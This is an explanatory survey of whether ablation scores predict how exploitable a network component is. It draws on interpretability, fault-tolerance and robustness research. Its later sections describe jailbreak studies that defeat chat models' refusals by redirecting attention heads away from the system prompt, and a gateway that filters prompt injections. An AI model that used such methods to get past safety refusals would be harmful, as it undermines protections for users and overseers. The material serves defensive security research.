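# Does removing a component show how exploitable it is? Ablation, masking and causal tracing compared with adversarial vulnerability

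## What removal measures and what exploitability means

Ablation means removing one part of an AI system and measuring how much worse the system performs. Researchers who study neural networks use it to find which internal parts carry out a task, and engineers use it to find which sensors, filters or checks justify their cost. Adversarial vulnerability is a different property, the extent to which an attacker can make a system misbehave. Both matter when a team decides what to protect. Teams often already have ablation scores, and they may naturally assume that the parts whose removal reduces performance most are also the parts through which an attacker could do the most damage.

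In self-driving cars, it matters whether removing a component from an object detector shows how exploitable that component is. Many detectors combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compares the reported accuracy of five such detectors with that of lidar-only versions. In the closest pair, the lidar-only network scored 0.692 and the combined one 0.699, where 1 would be perfect. A car of this kind detects objects almost as well without its cameras. Whether its makers can therefore ignore the cameras when they defend it against attack depends on what removal measures and what exploitability means.

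### Components

A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can remove, or an attacker can attack, separately from the rest. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) treat a trained network as a graph of simple functions, each taking values from earlier functions and passing a value on. They count every function with trained weights as a component, and the same network can be described by many such graphs, coarse or fine. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a component may be a neuron (a single number that varies with the input), an attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier text), an MLP block (a bank of neurons that processes each position in the text separately) or a whole layer.

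How finely a model is divided into components affects both the number of components and the results of removing them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks per model, or between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. They looked for the set of components behind each of six tasks. When the components were heads and blocks, removing another task's set cut accuracy on a task nearly as much as removing its own, with an average gap of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method used to find the sets. When the components were neurons, accuracy fell far more when they removed the task's own set. A large removal score for a head or block may therefore mean only that the component contributes to almost everything the model does.

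In larger systems, the components are sensors, tools, defence stages, or agents (language models that act through software tools). Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, study a typical example, a gateway called BARBICAN that inspects a language model's calls to outside tools. It looks for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in text the model will read. Fixed rules catch the obvious cases, a second stage compares each input with known categories of attack, and a small neural network classifies the borderline inputs.

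### Measuring a removal effect

The removal effect of a component is the change in a chosen score when someone removes the component and leaves everything else as it was. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M),

where M is the model, A the component and P the score, here a loss, so that a larger Δ means more damage. The score is a choice with consequences. If a component adds noise that changes a model's predictions without making them better or worse on average, its removal effect is zero when P compares predictions with the correct answers, and positive when P compares them with what the intact model predicted. Li and Janson use the comparison with the intact model.

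The condition that everything else stays the same also matters for the car. The lidar-only networks were trained separately, without camera images, so they learned to detect objects without them. Switching off the cameras in a running combined detector could reduce accuracy more than the comparison with those networks suggests. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence. They scrambled part of the input to running combined detectors, one sensor at a time, and accuracy fell considerably more when they scrambled the lidar data than when they scrambled the camera images.

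Later layers of a network always take some value from a component as input, so researchers "remove" the component by replacing its output with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage to the network's performance.

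Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of inputs and 5 on the other half, and the next step squares this output, so the model's answer is 1 or 25. When we change the component's output, we score the effect as the squared difference between the new answer and the original.

| Method | Value written in | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 313 |
| Resample ablation | 1 or 5, at random | 288 |
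| Mean ablation | 3 | 160 |
| Optimal ablation | about 3.61 | 144 |

Each method destroys the information about whether the component's output was 1 or 5, but the removal effect in the top row is more than twice that in the bottom row.

Li and Janson explain such gaps by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later computation needed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. In their example, a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give even odds, at a loss of about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the other input's value, the classifier gives the wrong answer with full confidence, and the loss is infinite. They argue that a component's importance should be judged by the best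 performance the model could have reached without it, and that any further loss is due to spoofing. Optimal ablation comes closest to this standard because no other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss. A random replacement does no better on average than the best constant.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must supply the right one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP block, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 17.7% of the resample score and 33.0% of the mean-ablation score. Most of the importance the older methods measured was damage caused by the replacement value. The ranking of the components also changed. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference, taking the replacement value from a matching sentence with other names. Rankings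 by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with that reference, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

Spoofing complicates the comparison with attacks, because attackers do it deliberately. A zero-ablation score already includes some accidental spoofing, so it may track exploitability better than a measure of importance that excludes it.

The evidence comes from only one small model and one task, and Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation leaves some spoofing behind when every possible value of a component carries strong information. The best constant may also activate routes through the network that the intact model did not rely on. The choice of ablation method does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same findings. Shah and colleagues accept that zeroing a component only pushes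 the network into unusual states and does not truly remove it, and they aim to predict the effect.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both has a large effect. Similarly, later parts of a network can make up for a removed one, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a study in which self-repair restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so the removed part looked less than a third as important as it was.

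Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that removing a signal reduces existing opposition to it, rather than switching on a reserve, as is usually assumed. They weakened a key signal in four language models by measured amounts and followed 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. In 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly with the amount removed, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are one intervention at different doses, which researchers don't control.

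Masking, a related technique, hides an input, a head or an internal state from the rest of the system so that it cannot affect the result. For example, a mask can block later positions in a text from using information from a particular word. Masking a head by multiplying its output by zero is the same as zero ablation. Kadem and Zheng also describe a version in which training learns an on-or-off mask for each head and penalises every head left on, so that the remaining heads are those needed for the task.

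A stage in a larger system can be switched off, but someone must decide what happens to the inputs it would have handled. The system can let them through (fail open), hold them as unresolved and so block them (fail closed), or follow whatever fallback its programmers wrote for an unavailable stage. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off BARBICAN's neural classifier in all three ways. Out of 25,000 decisions, 674 changed when the gateway failed open, 135 when it failed closed and 12 under its own fallback, a 56-fold range for one component. Of 19 layered defences they surveyed, 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution, and only one came with a full account of what happened to a deleted stage's traffic.

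Their alternative is substitution, in which the component runs as usual but the experimenter forces its output to a chosen value, such as "harmless" for every input. The routing around the component stays intact, so any change in the result comes from the component's output alone. Optimal ablation also substitutes a value, but chooses it to do as little damage as possible, while an attacker who controls the component can choose a value to do as much damage as possible.

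Activation patching overwrites an internal state with one saved from a run on another input. Causal tracing is a variant that corrupts the input, restores one internal state from the clean run and measures how much of the correct answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, whereas removing one tests whether it is necessary, and that a component can pass either test and fail the other.

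### Exploitability and the threat model

The best-known attacks on neural networks are adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model produce a wrong output chosen by the attacker. A component's exploitability is the largest harm an attacker can cause through it under a stated threat model, and it is undefined without one. The threat model specifies what the attacker can see, what they can change and what they want.

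The toy component's removal effect under optimal ablation is 144 regardless of the attacker, but the harm an attacker can do through it depends on what the attacker can see and control. An attacker who can alter inputs but cannot shift the component's output does no harm. One who can fix the output anywhere in its ordinary range of 1 to 5, without seeing the input, causes an average error of at most 288. If the attacker also sees each input and always supplies the opposite value, the error is 576. An attacker who can set the output to any number up to 10 can cause an error of 7,713.

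NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers little or nothing beyond what its ordinary interface returns, and grey-box attackers something in between. Three kinds of access matter most for components:

- Input access. The attacker sends queries or alters what the system takes in, and reaches a component only through whatever the earlier parts pass on.
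- Control of one component's output. The attacker has taken over a sensor, tool or agent, or writes the web page that a tool fetches. The result is a compromised component, one that still runs but whose output the attacker chooses.
- Write access to weights. The attacker can edit the network itself, for example by tampering with a model before others download it, and can plant behaviour that was never there.

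Attackers' goals also differ from what most ablation studies measure, which is accuracy or loss on ordinary inputs. NIST lists these goals as loss of availability, loss of integrity (the system produces what the attacker wants) and loss of privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. A tool that contributes nothing to accuracy may still have access to private files, and measuring accuracy would not reveal a leak.

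Researchers seldom know the largest possible harm, so they run attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. A high rate proves that the component is exploitable under the test conditions. A low rate is weaker evidence that it is not exploitable. A better attack may exist, so measured exploitability is a lower bound. Once the score, inputs and removal method are fixed, researchers can measure the removal effect directly, without searching for a stronger attack.

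### The question and its four cases

To compare removal effect with exploitability, a researcher can rank the components of one system by each measure, using a fixed threat model for exploitability, and check whether the rankings agree. The researcher needs to specify what value replaces a removed component, or what "off" means, and what access and goal the attacker has. Otherwise, a mismatch may come from a change of task or score between the two measurements.

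Any component falls into one of four cases, shown here with invented examples.

| | High exploitability | Low exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| High removal effect | The only filter on incoming messages, which an attacker can evade by rewording | An early layer on which every answer depends, but whose output the permitted inputs can barely shift |
| Low removal effect | A rarely used payment tool whose output an attacker controls | A neuron whose output carries almost no weight in later layers |

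The cell a component belongs in can depend on the threat model. For example, an attacker who can change the model's weights may be able to hide something in the neuron in the bottom-right cell.

If removal effect and exploitability are both high or both low for most components, removal effects are a fair guide to what needs protection. The more serious exceptions are components with low removal effects and high exploitability, because neglecting one leaves the network open to attack. Guarding a component with a high removal effect and low exploitability only wastes some effort. A strong overall correlation can hide a serious exception. In a network of 300,000 neurons, the rankings by removal effect and by exploitability could agree almost perfectly even though the one neuron an attacker needs is near the bottom of the removal ranking.

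## What theory says about removal and attack

Ablation and attack both replace a component's output and are scored by the rise in the system's loss, so much of the relationship between removal effect and exploitability follows from the definitions alone. The derivation below is original.

### A floor without a ceiling

Let L be the loss on one input, c a component and r the value that replaces its output in an ablation. With E for the average over ordinary inputs, the removal effect is

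I(c) = E[L with c set to r] − E[L].

Let U(c) be the set of values that the attacker can make c output under the threat model. Exploitability is then

V(c) = E[max over u in U(c) of L with c set to u] − E[L].

The maximum is inside the average because this attacker sees each input before choosing u.

Suppose that r always belongs to U(c) and that L is the same in both formulas. The attacker could choose r on every input, so the attacker's best choice does at least as much damage as the ablation. Averaging over inputs gives V(c) ≥ I(c), so a component whose removal does great damage is at least that exploitable. The argument puts no upper limit on V(c), so a component with a small removal effect could be exploitable to any degree.

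The inequality also holds for an attacker who cannot see the inputs and must choose one value in advance. That attacker looks for the constant with the highest average loss, whereas Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the one with the lowest. Zero and mean ablation fall between them. If several ablation methods all use values within the attacker's reach, the one with the largest score gives the most informative lower bound, and optimal ablation gives the least informative.

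Both conditions can fail. The first fails for the previous section's toy component if the attacker can only set it to values in its ordinary range, which excludes zero. An attacker who is limited in this way and can't see the input does less damage (at most 288) than zero ablation (313). In a large network, an attacker who can only alter the inputs may be unable to make a whole layer output zeros, and a very high zero-ablation score for that layer would then guarantee nothing about attacks.

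The second condition fails when the attacker's goal differs from what the researcher scores, as with a tool that adds nothing to accuracy but can leak private files. Neither measure then limits the other. Counting leaked records in both measurements would make the inequality valid again. But switching a tool off usually stops leaks through it, so the removal effect would be zero or negative, and a lower bound at or below zero doesn't help decide what to protect.

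### When the rankings agree

Even without a ceiling, removal effects could put components in the right order. A sum of two sensor readings shows what this requires. Suppose a controller computes

y = a + 0.1b,

where a varies between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5, and b normally stays near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who takes over the second sensor can push b as high as 50. The harm is the distance that y moves from its proper value.

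| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in y when the reading is set to zero | 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| Largest change in y under attack | 1 | about 5 |
| Attack divided by removal | 2 | about 500 |

Removing a has 50 times the effect of removing b, but b is five times as dangerous as a under attack. The inequality in the previous subsection holds for both readings and does not rule out this reversal.

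In any weighted sum, replacing a component with a set value moves the result by the component's weight times its usual distance from that value. If the replacement is the component's average, this distance is its normal variation. An attack moves the result by the same weight times the attacker's reach, which is the furthest distance the attacker can push the component. Dividing exploitability by removal effect therefore cancels the weight and leaves the attacker's reach divided by the normal variation. If this ratio is the same for every component, exploitability is a fixed multiple of removal effect and the two rankings agree. If the ratio varies, a component with a smaller removal effect is more exploitable than another when its ratio is larger by a greater factor than its removal effect is smaller. In the example, b's ratio is 250 times a's, but its removal effect is only 50 times smaller,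 so b is more exploitable.

Rankings of components by removal and by attack should therefore agree most when the attacker can change each component's output about as much as it varies in ordinary use, for example by replaying outputs recorded on other inputs. They should agree least when some components' outputs vary little in ordinary use but could vary widely.

An engineer could protect the controller by rejecting any value of b beyond ±1. The attacker could then change y by only about 0.1 through b, and a would again be the more dangerous reading. The removal effect of b would stay the same because ordinary readings never come close to the limit, so no ablation study on ordinary inputs could show whether the limit was in place.

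The algebra is exact only for weighted sums. If one component switches others on and off, the effect of a change depends on what the other components are doing, so the ratio of reach to variation is no longer enough to compare the effects of removal and attack.

### Three reviewers

Voting is a simple example. Suppose three reviewers examine each request, and all three refuse bad requests and approve good ones. Removing one reviewer leaves two who agree, so the decision stays the same under any sensible voting rule. But the effect of controlling one reviewer depends on the rule.

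| Rule | Remove one reviewer | Control one: bad request approved? | Control one: good request blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if any approves | No change | Yes | No |
| Approve if most approve | No change | No | No |
| Approve if all approve | No change | No | Yes |

Under the first rule, an absent reviewer has the same effect as one who refuses everything. Refusal is the least useful vote for an attacker who wants a bad request approved, so removal tests the least harmful case. Under the third rule, an absent reviewer has the same effect as one who approves everything, which is the vote this attacker would choose. Removal effect and exploitability are then equal, even when the reviewers disagree. For example, if only one reviewer recognises a certain kind of bad request, it gets through whether the attacker removes that reviewer or controls them. In general, V(c) equals I(c) when,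 on every input, the replacement value is the most harmful one available to the attacker.

This equality holds for only one goal. Someone who wants to block good requests needs to control only one reviewer under the third rule, and removal again does not reveal this weakness.

The table also assumes that the system ignores a missing vote. If the software instead counts a missing vote as an approval, removing one reviewer under the first rule approves every request. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş faced the same ambiguity when they switched off a stage of their gateway. They also derive a limit on how many decisions a stage can change through its verdicts.

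Heimersheim and Nanda describe similar structures inside neural networks as AND gates, which need all their inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. If two attention heads feed an OR gate, corrupting one of them changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal. If both are corrupted, restoring either one brings back the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that backup heads, which cause some self-repair, act as OR gates. An attacker who wants to switch on such a gate is in the second situation, where the signal is absent and one head is enough to supply it. Inserting a signal can therefore reveal a weakness that removing one will miss.

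### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Computer scientists who design distributed systems have long distinguished components that stop from components that send false information. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, calls a failure fail-stop if the component halts in a way that others can detect. In a Byzantine failure, the component may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously, and may collude with other faulty components. Removing a component corresponds to a fail-stop failure, often called a crash, while compromising one corresponds to a Byzantine failure. Lecture notes by Canini list hacks among the causes of Byzantine faults, along with software bugs and hardware failures.

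A system needs more redundancy to survive components that give wrong answers than to survive components that stop. Schneider considers a service that runs identical copies of a program on separate machines. If faulty machines only stop, t + 1 copies are enough to survive t failures, because any copy still running gives the correct answer. If faulty machines can send wrong answers, the service needs 2t + 1 copies and a majority vote, so that correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

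The requirement rises again when the machines must agree among themselves. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

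With three generals, one traitor can prevent the loyal generals from reaching agreement. If the first lieutenant is ordered to attack and the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat, the first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because he sees the same messages in both cases. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to show that tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, and they give a procedure that works with that number.

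| Type of failure | Copies needed for t faults | For 1 fault | For 5 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty copies stop, and others can detect it | t + 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty copies send false answers, and the user takes a majority | 2t + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Faulty copies send false messages, and the copies must agree among themselves | 3t + 1 | 4 | 16 |

The exact number of copies needed depends on the assumptions. Canini gives 2f + 1 copies to survive f crashes under Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols that have to work even when a slow machine looks the same as a crashed one.

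A system of two identical machines keeps working when an engineer unplugs either one, but fails when one sends false answers that users cannot recognise as false. In the Byzantine generals problem, missing messages are also much easier to handle than false ones. Lamport and colleagues assume that a lieutenant can detect a missing message and then follow a default order to retreat. They attribute the difficulty of the problem to the traitors' ability to lie. When generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, a commander who sends two different orders exposes the deception, and the procedure works with any number of traitors. Like the limit on b in the controller, signatures reduce what a compromised component can get others to believe without changing the effect of removing it.

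Under majority voting, how exploitable a component is also depends on how the others vote. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. In the example of the three reviewers, an attacker who controls one reviewer decides exactly those requests on which the other two disagree. If the test included only requests that all three find easy, removing any one reviewer would change nothing, and a controlled reviewer would also look harmless.

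### Averages and single bad values

In many AI systems, components contribute numbers to a sum rather than votes. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies training spread over many machines. Each worker proposes a change to the model, and a central server averages the proposals. If a proposal does not arrive, the server uses zero in its place, which amounts to a zero ablation of that worker.

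They prove that a single Byzantine worker can make the server adopt any change, provided the worker knows the other proposals. Suppose nine honest workers each propose 1. If the tenth is missing and counts as 0, the average falls to 0.9. To make the average −5, the tenth sends −59. The proof covers every weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero. Giving a worker a smaller weight doesn't prevent the attack, because the worker can send a proportionally larger number. This is the controller example with no upper limit on b, since each worker has a small removal effect but can completely control the result.

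Blanchard and colleagues propose changing how the server combines the proposals. Their rule, Krum, scores each proposal by its distance from its nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score. For n workers of which f are Byzantine, they prove that Krum works if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest proposals do not vary too much. A simpler rule, which picks the proposal closest to all the others, withstands one Byzantine worker but can fail against two. The first worker sends an extreme value that moves the centre of all the proposals away from the honest ones, and the second proposes the new centre. Testing the workers one at a time would not reveal this failure, even if the tester substituted the worst possible value each time.

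Statisticians make the same distinction between losing a data point and corrupting it. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) measures how much a conclusion can change when an analyst drops a small share of the data. It distinguishes this sensitivity from robustness to gross errors, where a few data points may take arbitrarily wrong values. Ordinary regression has no protection against gross errors, even when dropping a few points would change little.

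The usual measure of protection against gross errors is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an average of n values it is 1/n, as *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) explains, and for a median it is about one half. Because an estimate can become useless long before that point, Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a more practical measure, the largest error that m corrupted observations can cause. With m = 1, this is close to exploitability as defined above, but for an observation instead of a component.

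### Neurons as faulty machines

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, apply the theory of faulty machines to neural networks, treating each neuron as a machine that can fail independently. A crashed neuron outputs zero, as in zero ablation, and a Byzantine neuron outputs an arbitrary value. They ask how many neurons can fail, without retraining, before the network's error exceeds a permitted level.

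Suppose an intact network with one layer of neurons stays within ε′ of the correct answer on every input, and its users can tolerate an error of ε. Each neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network adds up these outputs with different weights, the largest of which is w. A crash can then change the result by at most w, so the network tolerates any set of crashed neurons up to the number

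(ε − ε′) / w.

If the intact network has an error of 0.02, the permitted error is 0.10 and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any eight neurons and stay within the permitted error. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no better general guarantee is possible. In the worst case, the neurons with the largest weights crash on an input for which they would all have been close to their maximum output.

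A network cannot tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if there is no limit on its output, because a neuron in the last layer can always send a value large enough to push the answer outside the permitted error. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume a limit, C, on how strong a false signal can be. In the network above, a limit of 3 reduces the guarantee from eight neurons to two, and a limit of 10 reduces it to none. In deeper networks, the error grows at every later layer with the size of the weights, the number of working neurons and the steepness of each neuron's response. The formulas for crashed and Byzantine neurons are the same except that the Byzantine formula uses C where the crash formula uses 1, the most a neuron normally sends.

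If every neuron has the same limit C, the neurons with the most influence on the answer do the most damage here, whether they are removed or controlled by an attacker. Keeping the weights small protects against both, although El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that the network then needs more neurons to do the same work.

However, the agreement is between two worst cases, while ablation studies usually report an average. A neuron may have the largest weight in its layer and still output almost nothing on ordinary inputs. Removing such a dormant neuron has an average effect close to zero. In the worst-case formula for crashes, it is still among the most important neurons, because some input might activate it fully. To make removal scores reflect exploitability, researchers could start by reporting the largest effect over a wide range of inputs alongside the average. The theory also assumes that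 a neuron's output cannot exceed 1. Many current networks use neurons with no such maximum, so any limit has to come from another part of the design.

### When the attack is a removal

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker overloads or disables a component to stop it working. If the attacker can do nothing else to c, U(c) contains only the value that the rest of the system receives when c is off. The maximum in the formula for V(c) is then taken over that single value, so exploitability equals removal effect.

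In practice, this requires the experiment to match the attack in several ways. Removing a component must have the same effect as disabling it in the running system, which may fail open or fail closed. The inputs must also match, since an attacker can choose when to attack. If a filter is needed to decide one request in a thousand correctly, removing it raises the average error rate by 0.001, but an attacker who disables it and then sends that request succeeds every time. If an attacker disables several components at once, the experiment must remove the same group, because removing redundant components one at a time can understate their importance.

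Accidental failures don't involve this kind of choice. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error that results when a small random subset of neurons crashes, as happens in neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on biological neurons). Such a bound helps engineers compare the reliability of designs, but it doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker would not pick neurons at random.

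Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured how much it matters which nodes are removed from a communication network. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate accidents, or starting with those that had the most links, to imitate an informed attacker. They measured the effect by the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. They compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many.

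Albert and colleagues found that the scale-free network kept its average path length when 5% of its nodes failed at random, but that the length doubled when the 5% with the most links were removed. In the more uniform network, random and targeted removal had similar effects because no node mattered much more than another. On a map of 6,209 networks that make up the Internet, removing a random 2.5% had no effect on path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. For this type of attack, an attacker only needs to know which removals do the most damage. However, path length measures only lost connections. An attacker who controlled a hub could also read or misdirect the traffic passing through it, so these results are again a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

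Albert and colleagues chose their targets by counting links, which is only a stand-in for the effect of removing a node. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue that it is a poor one for the Internet's physical routers. They drew networks with the same set of link counts but very different arrangements. In some, the best-connected nodes held the network together, but in one modelled on Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, they were at the edge, where removing them would have only local effects. Engineers have reasons to build networks this way. A router can handle only so much traffic, so one with many links must run each of them slowly, and long-distance links are expensive enough that designers use few of them. Doyle and colleagues calculated that the Abilene-like network could carry about 118 times as much traffic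 as the one built most strongly around hubs.

Albert and colleagues mapped connections between whole networks on the Internet, while Doyle and colleagues looked at individual routers, so the objection does not overturn the measured increase in path length. It does show that link counts can mislead even an attacker who only wants to remove parts of the network. Disabling the routers with the most links would mostly cut off users at the edge and leave the backbone running.

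## Experiments that removed and attacked the same parts of a network

In theory, a component's removal effect gives at most a lower bound on its exploitability, so researchers have to measure exploitability separately. None of the studies below makes the full comparison of rankings described earlier, but some removed and attacked the same group of components, or at least the same region of a network.

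### Heads that read the system prompt

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. A chat model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and may tell the model what to refuse. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier pieces of text. Srivastava and Panda scored every head by the average share of its attention that went to the system prompt while the model wrote its answer, and called the 20 highest-scoring heads in each model its safety heads. The top head in Mistral-7B gave the system prompt 74% of its attention.

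One experiment zeroed the outputs of the top 5, 10, 15 and then 20 heads and gave the model 50 harmful requests. The other left every head in place and attacked the three layers that attended most to the system prompt. The attack adds a little text to the request, which draws attention in those layers away from the system prompt. The attacker knows the model's weights but can change only the input.

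| Model | Refusals lost after zeroing 20 heads | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 39 | 72 of 200 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1 of 49 | 60 of 200 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 50 | 2 of 200 |

Zeroing five heads had the same effect as zeroing 20, and zeroing 20 randomly chosen other heads lost no refusals at all.

The first column includes only requests that the intact model refused, while the second includes all 200, some of which the model might have answered without an attack. This probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. Also, 68 of the 200 requests came with supporting context, but none of the 50 did. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because one lost refusal in 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, and the 95% confidence interval for the attack on Mistral starts at 29.5%.

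In Mistral and LLaMA, removing a group of heads has almost no effect, even though the heads are in a region that an attacker can exploit. In Gemma, both the effect of removal and the exploitability are low. Gemma's 20 heads are spread over 14 layers, and no layer holds more than 18% of their combined score, compared with 52% in a single layer of LLaMA. Srivastava and Panda suggest that this spread protects Gemma, because an attack on three layers leaves the others still processing the system prompt. They treat this as an observation about three models, which also differ in their training data and safety training.

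### Did the harm run through those heads?

Srivastava and Panda's explanation resembles the distinction between crash and Byzantine faults. If a head stops working, the other heads and the MLP blocks still carry enough of the refusal signal. If an attacker redirects the head's attention, it still produces an output, but computes it from the wrong text, and later layers use that output as if it were normal. On one request to Mistral, the top head gave 76% of its attention to the system prompt and the model refused. Under attack, the same head gave 74% of its attention to the added text and the model complied.

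The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Srivastava and Panda chose the heads by what they attend to. Unlike attackers who select targets by masking heads, they did not first measure the effect of removing each one. A head might read the system prompt for the tone or format of the answer, and safety training can teach a model to refuse without instructions. If the 20 heads contribute little to refusal, zeroing them would change nothing, and other parts would have nothing to compensate for. Deleting the system prompt and counting refusals would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model still refused, the attack could not have worked merely by hiding the instructions.

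The attack also reached far more than 20 heads. Three layers of Mistral or LLaMA contain 96 heads, and changed input text can affect all 1,024. Srivastava and Panda aimed a version of the attack at just those 20 heads in a preliminary trial on ten requests. It succeeded five times on Mistral, three times on LLaMA and never on Gemma. This shows that an attacker can design an attack to target those heads, but not that the damage passed through them.

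Another version of the attack tried only to make the model comply, without targeting attention. On Mistral, it succeeded on four of the ten requests, as many as the attack on the three layers, so misdirected attention may be a side effect in that model. On LLaMA, it never succeeded, while the two targeted versions succeeded three times each, and in all 60 successful attacks in the main experiment the heads' attention to the system prompt had fallen by more than 55%. The evidence that attention matters is better for LLaMA, although ten requests are too few to be confident.

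Swapping the heads' outputs between runs could settle the question. A researcher could record the outputs of the 20 heads during a successful attack and write them into a run on the original request, with no added text. If the model then complied, controlling those heads would be enough to cause the harm. Restoring the heads' normal outputs during an attack would test whether the attack needs them. Srivastava and Panda left this kind of patching to future work, along with mean ablation. They removed heads only by zeroing them, and another replacement, such as the heads' outputs on the same request without a system prompt, might have eliminated more refusals.

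They also classified answers by searching for refusal phrases, so a garbled or useless answer without one would count as a successful attack, although they argue that this method cannot inflate the success rate. The low numbers after ablation are more reliable, because the same error would have made removal look more harmful than it was.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, instead removed parts that had become active during an attack. They tried 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four succeeded. For each of the four, they compared the activity of the model's internal features (learned patterns of neuron activity) with their activity on a harmless prompt, then zeroed the three features whose activity had risen most. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases.

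Wagle and colleagues suggest that successful attacks spread their effect over many features, which compensate for one another. Their discussion also includes a simpler possible explanation. They chose features by activity rather than by influence on the answer, and the three features made up only about 15% of the newly active total. Four cases also give little evidence of how often such a removal would work, since zero successes in four is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%.

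### What a graded change reveals about self-repair

Both explanations rely on self-repair, which researchers first described after deleting parts of networks. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect after finding that later layers of a language model, Chinchilla 7B, partly made up for layers the researchers had removed. A deletion only compares the network with and without a component. If another part contributes more when the component is gone, it may have switched on in response to the loss, or it may always respond in proportion to the component's signal. The two explanations predict the same result for a deletion.

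Ahmad and colleagues could separate them because they changed the signal in steps. Their four models judged whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers set these neurons to values along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value for the statement, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later part of the model contributed to the correct answer.

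The roughly linear response described earlier has the form

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at the halfway point and γ is the slope. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose its own contribution is 1 and its slope is −3. In the intact model it contributes −2, so it works against the correct answer. With the signal removed it contributes 1, and with the signal reversed it contributes 4. A researcher who only deleted the signal would see the contribution rise from −2 to 1 and might conclude that a backup had switched on. A backup of that kind should stay flat until enough of the signal has gone and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

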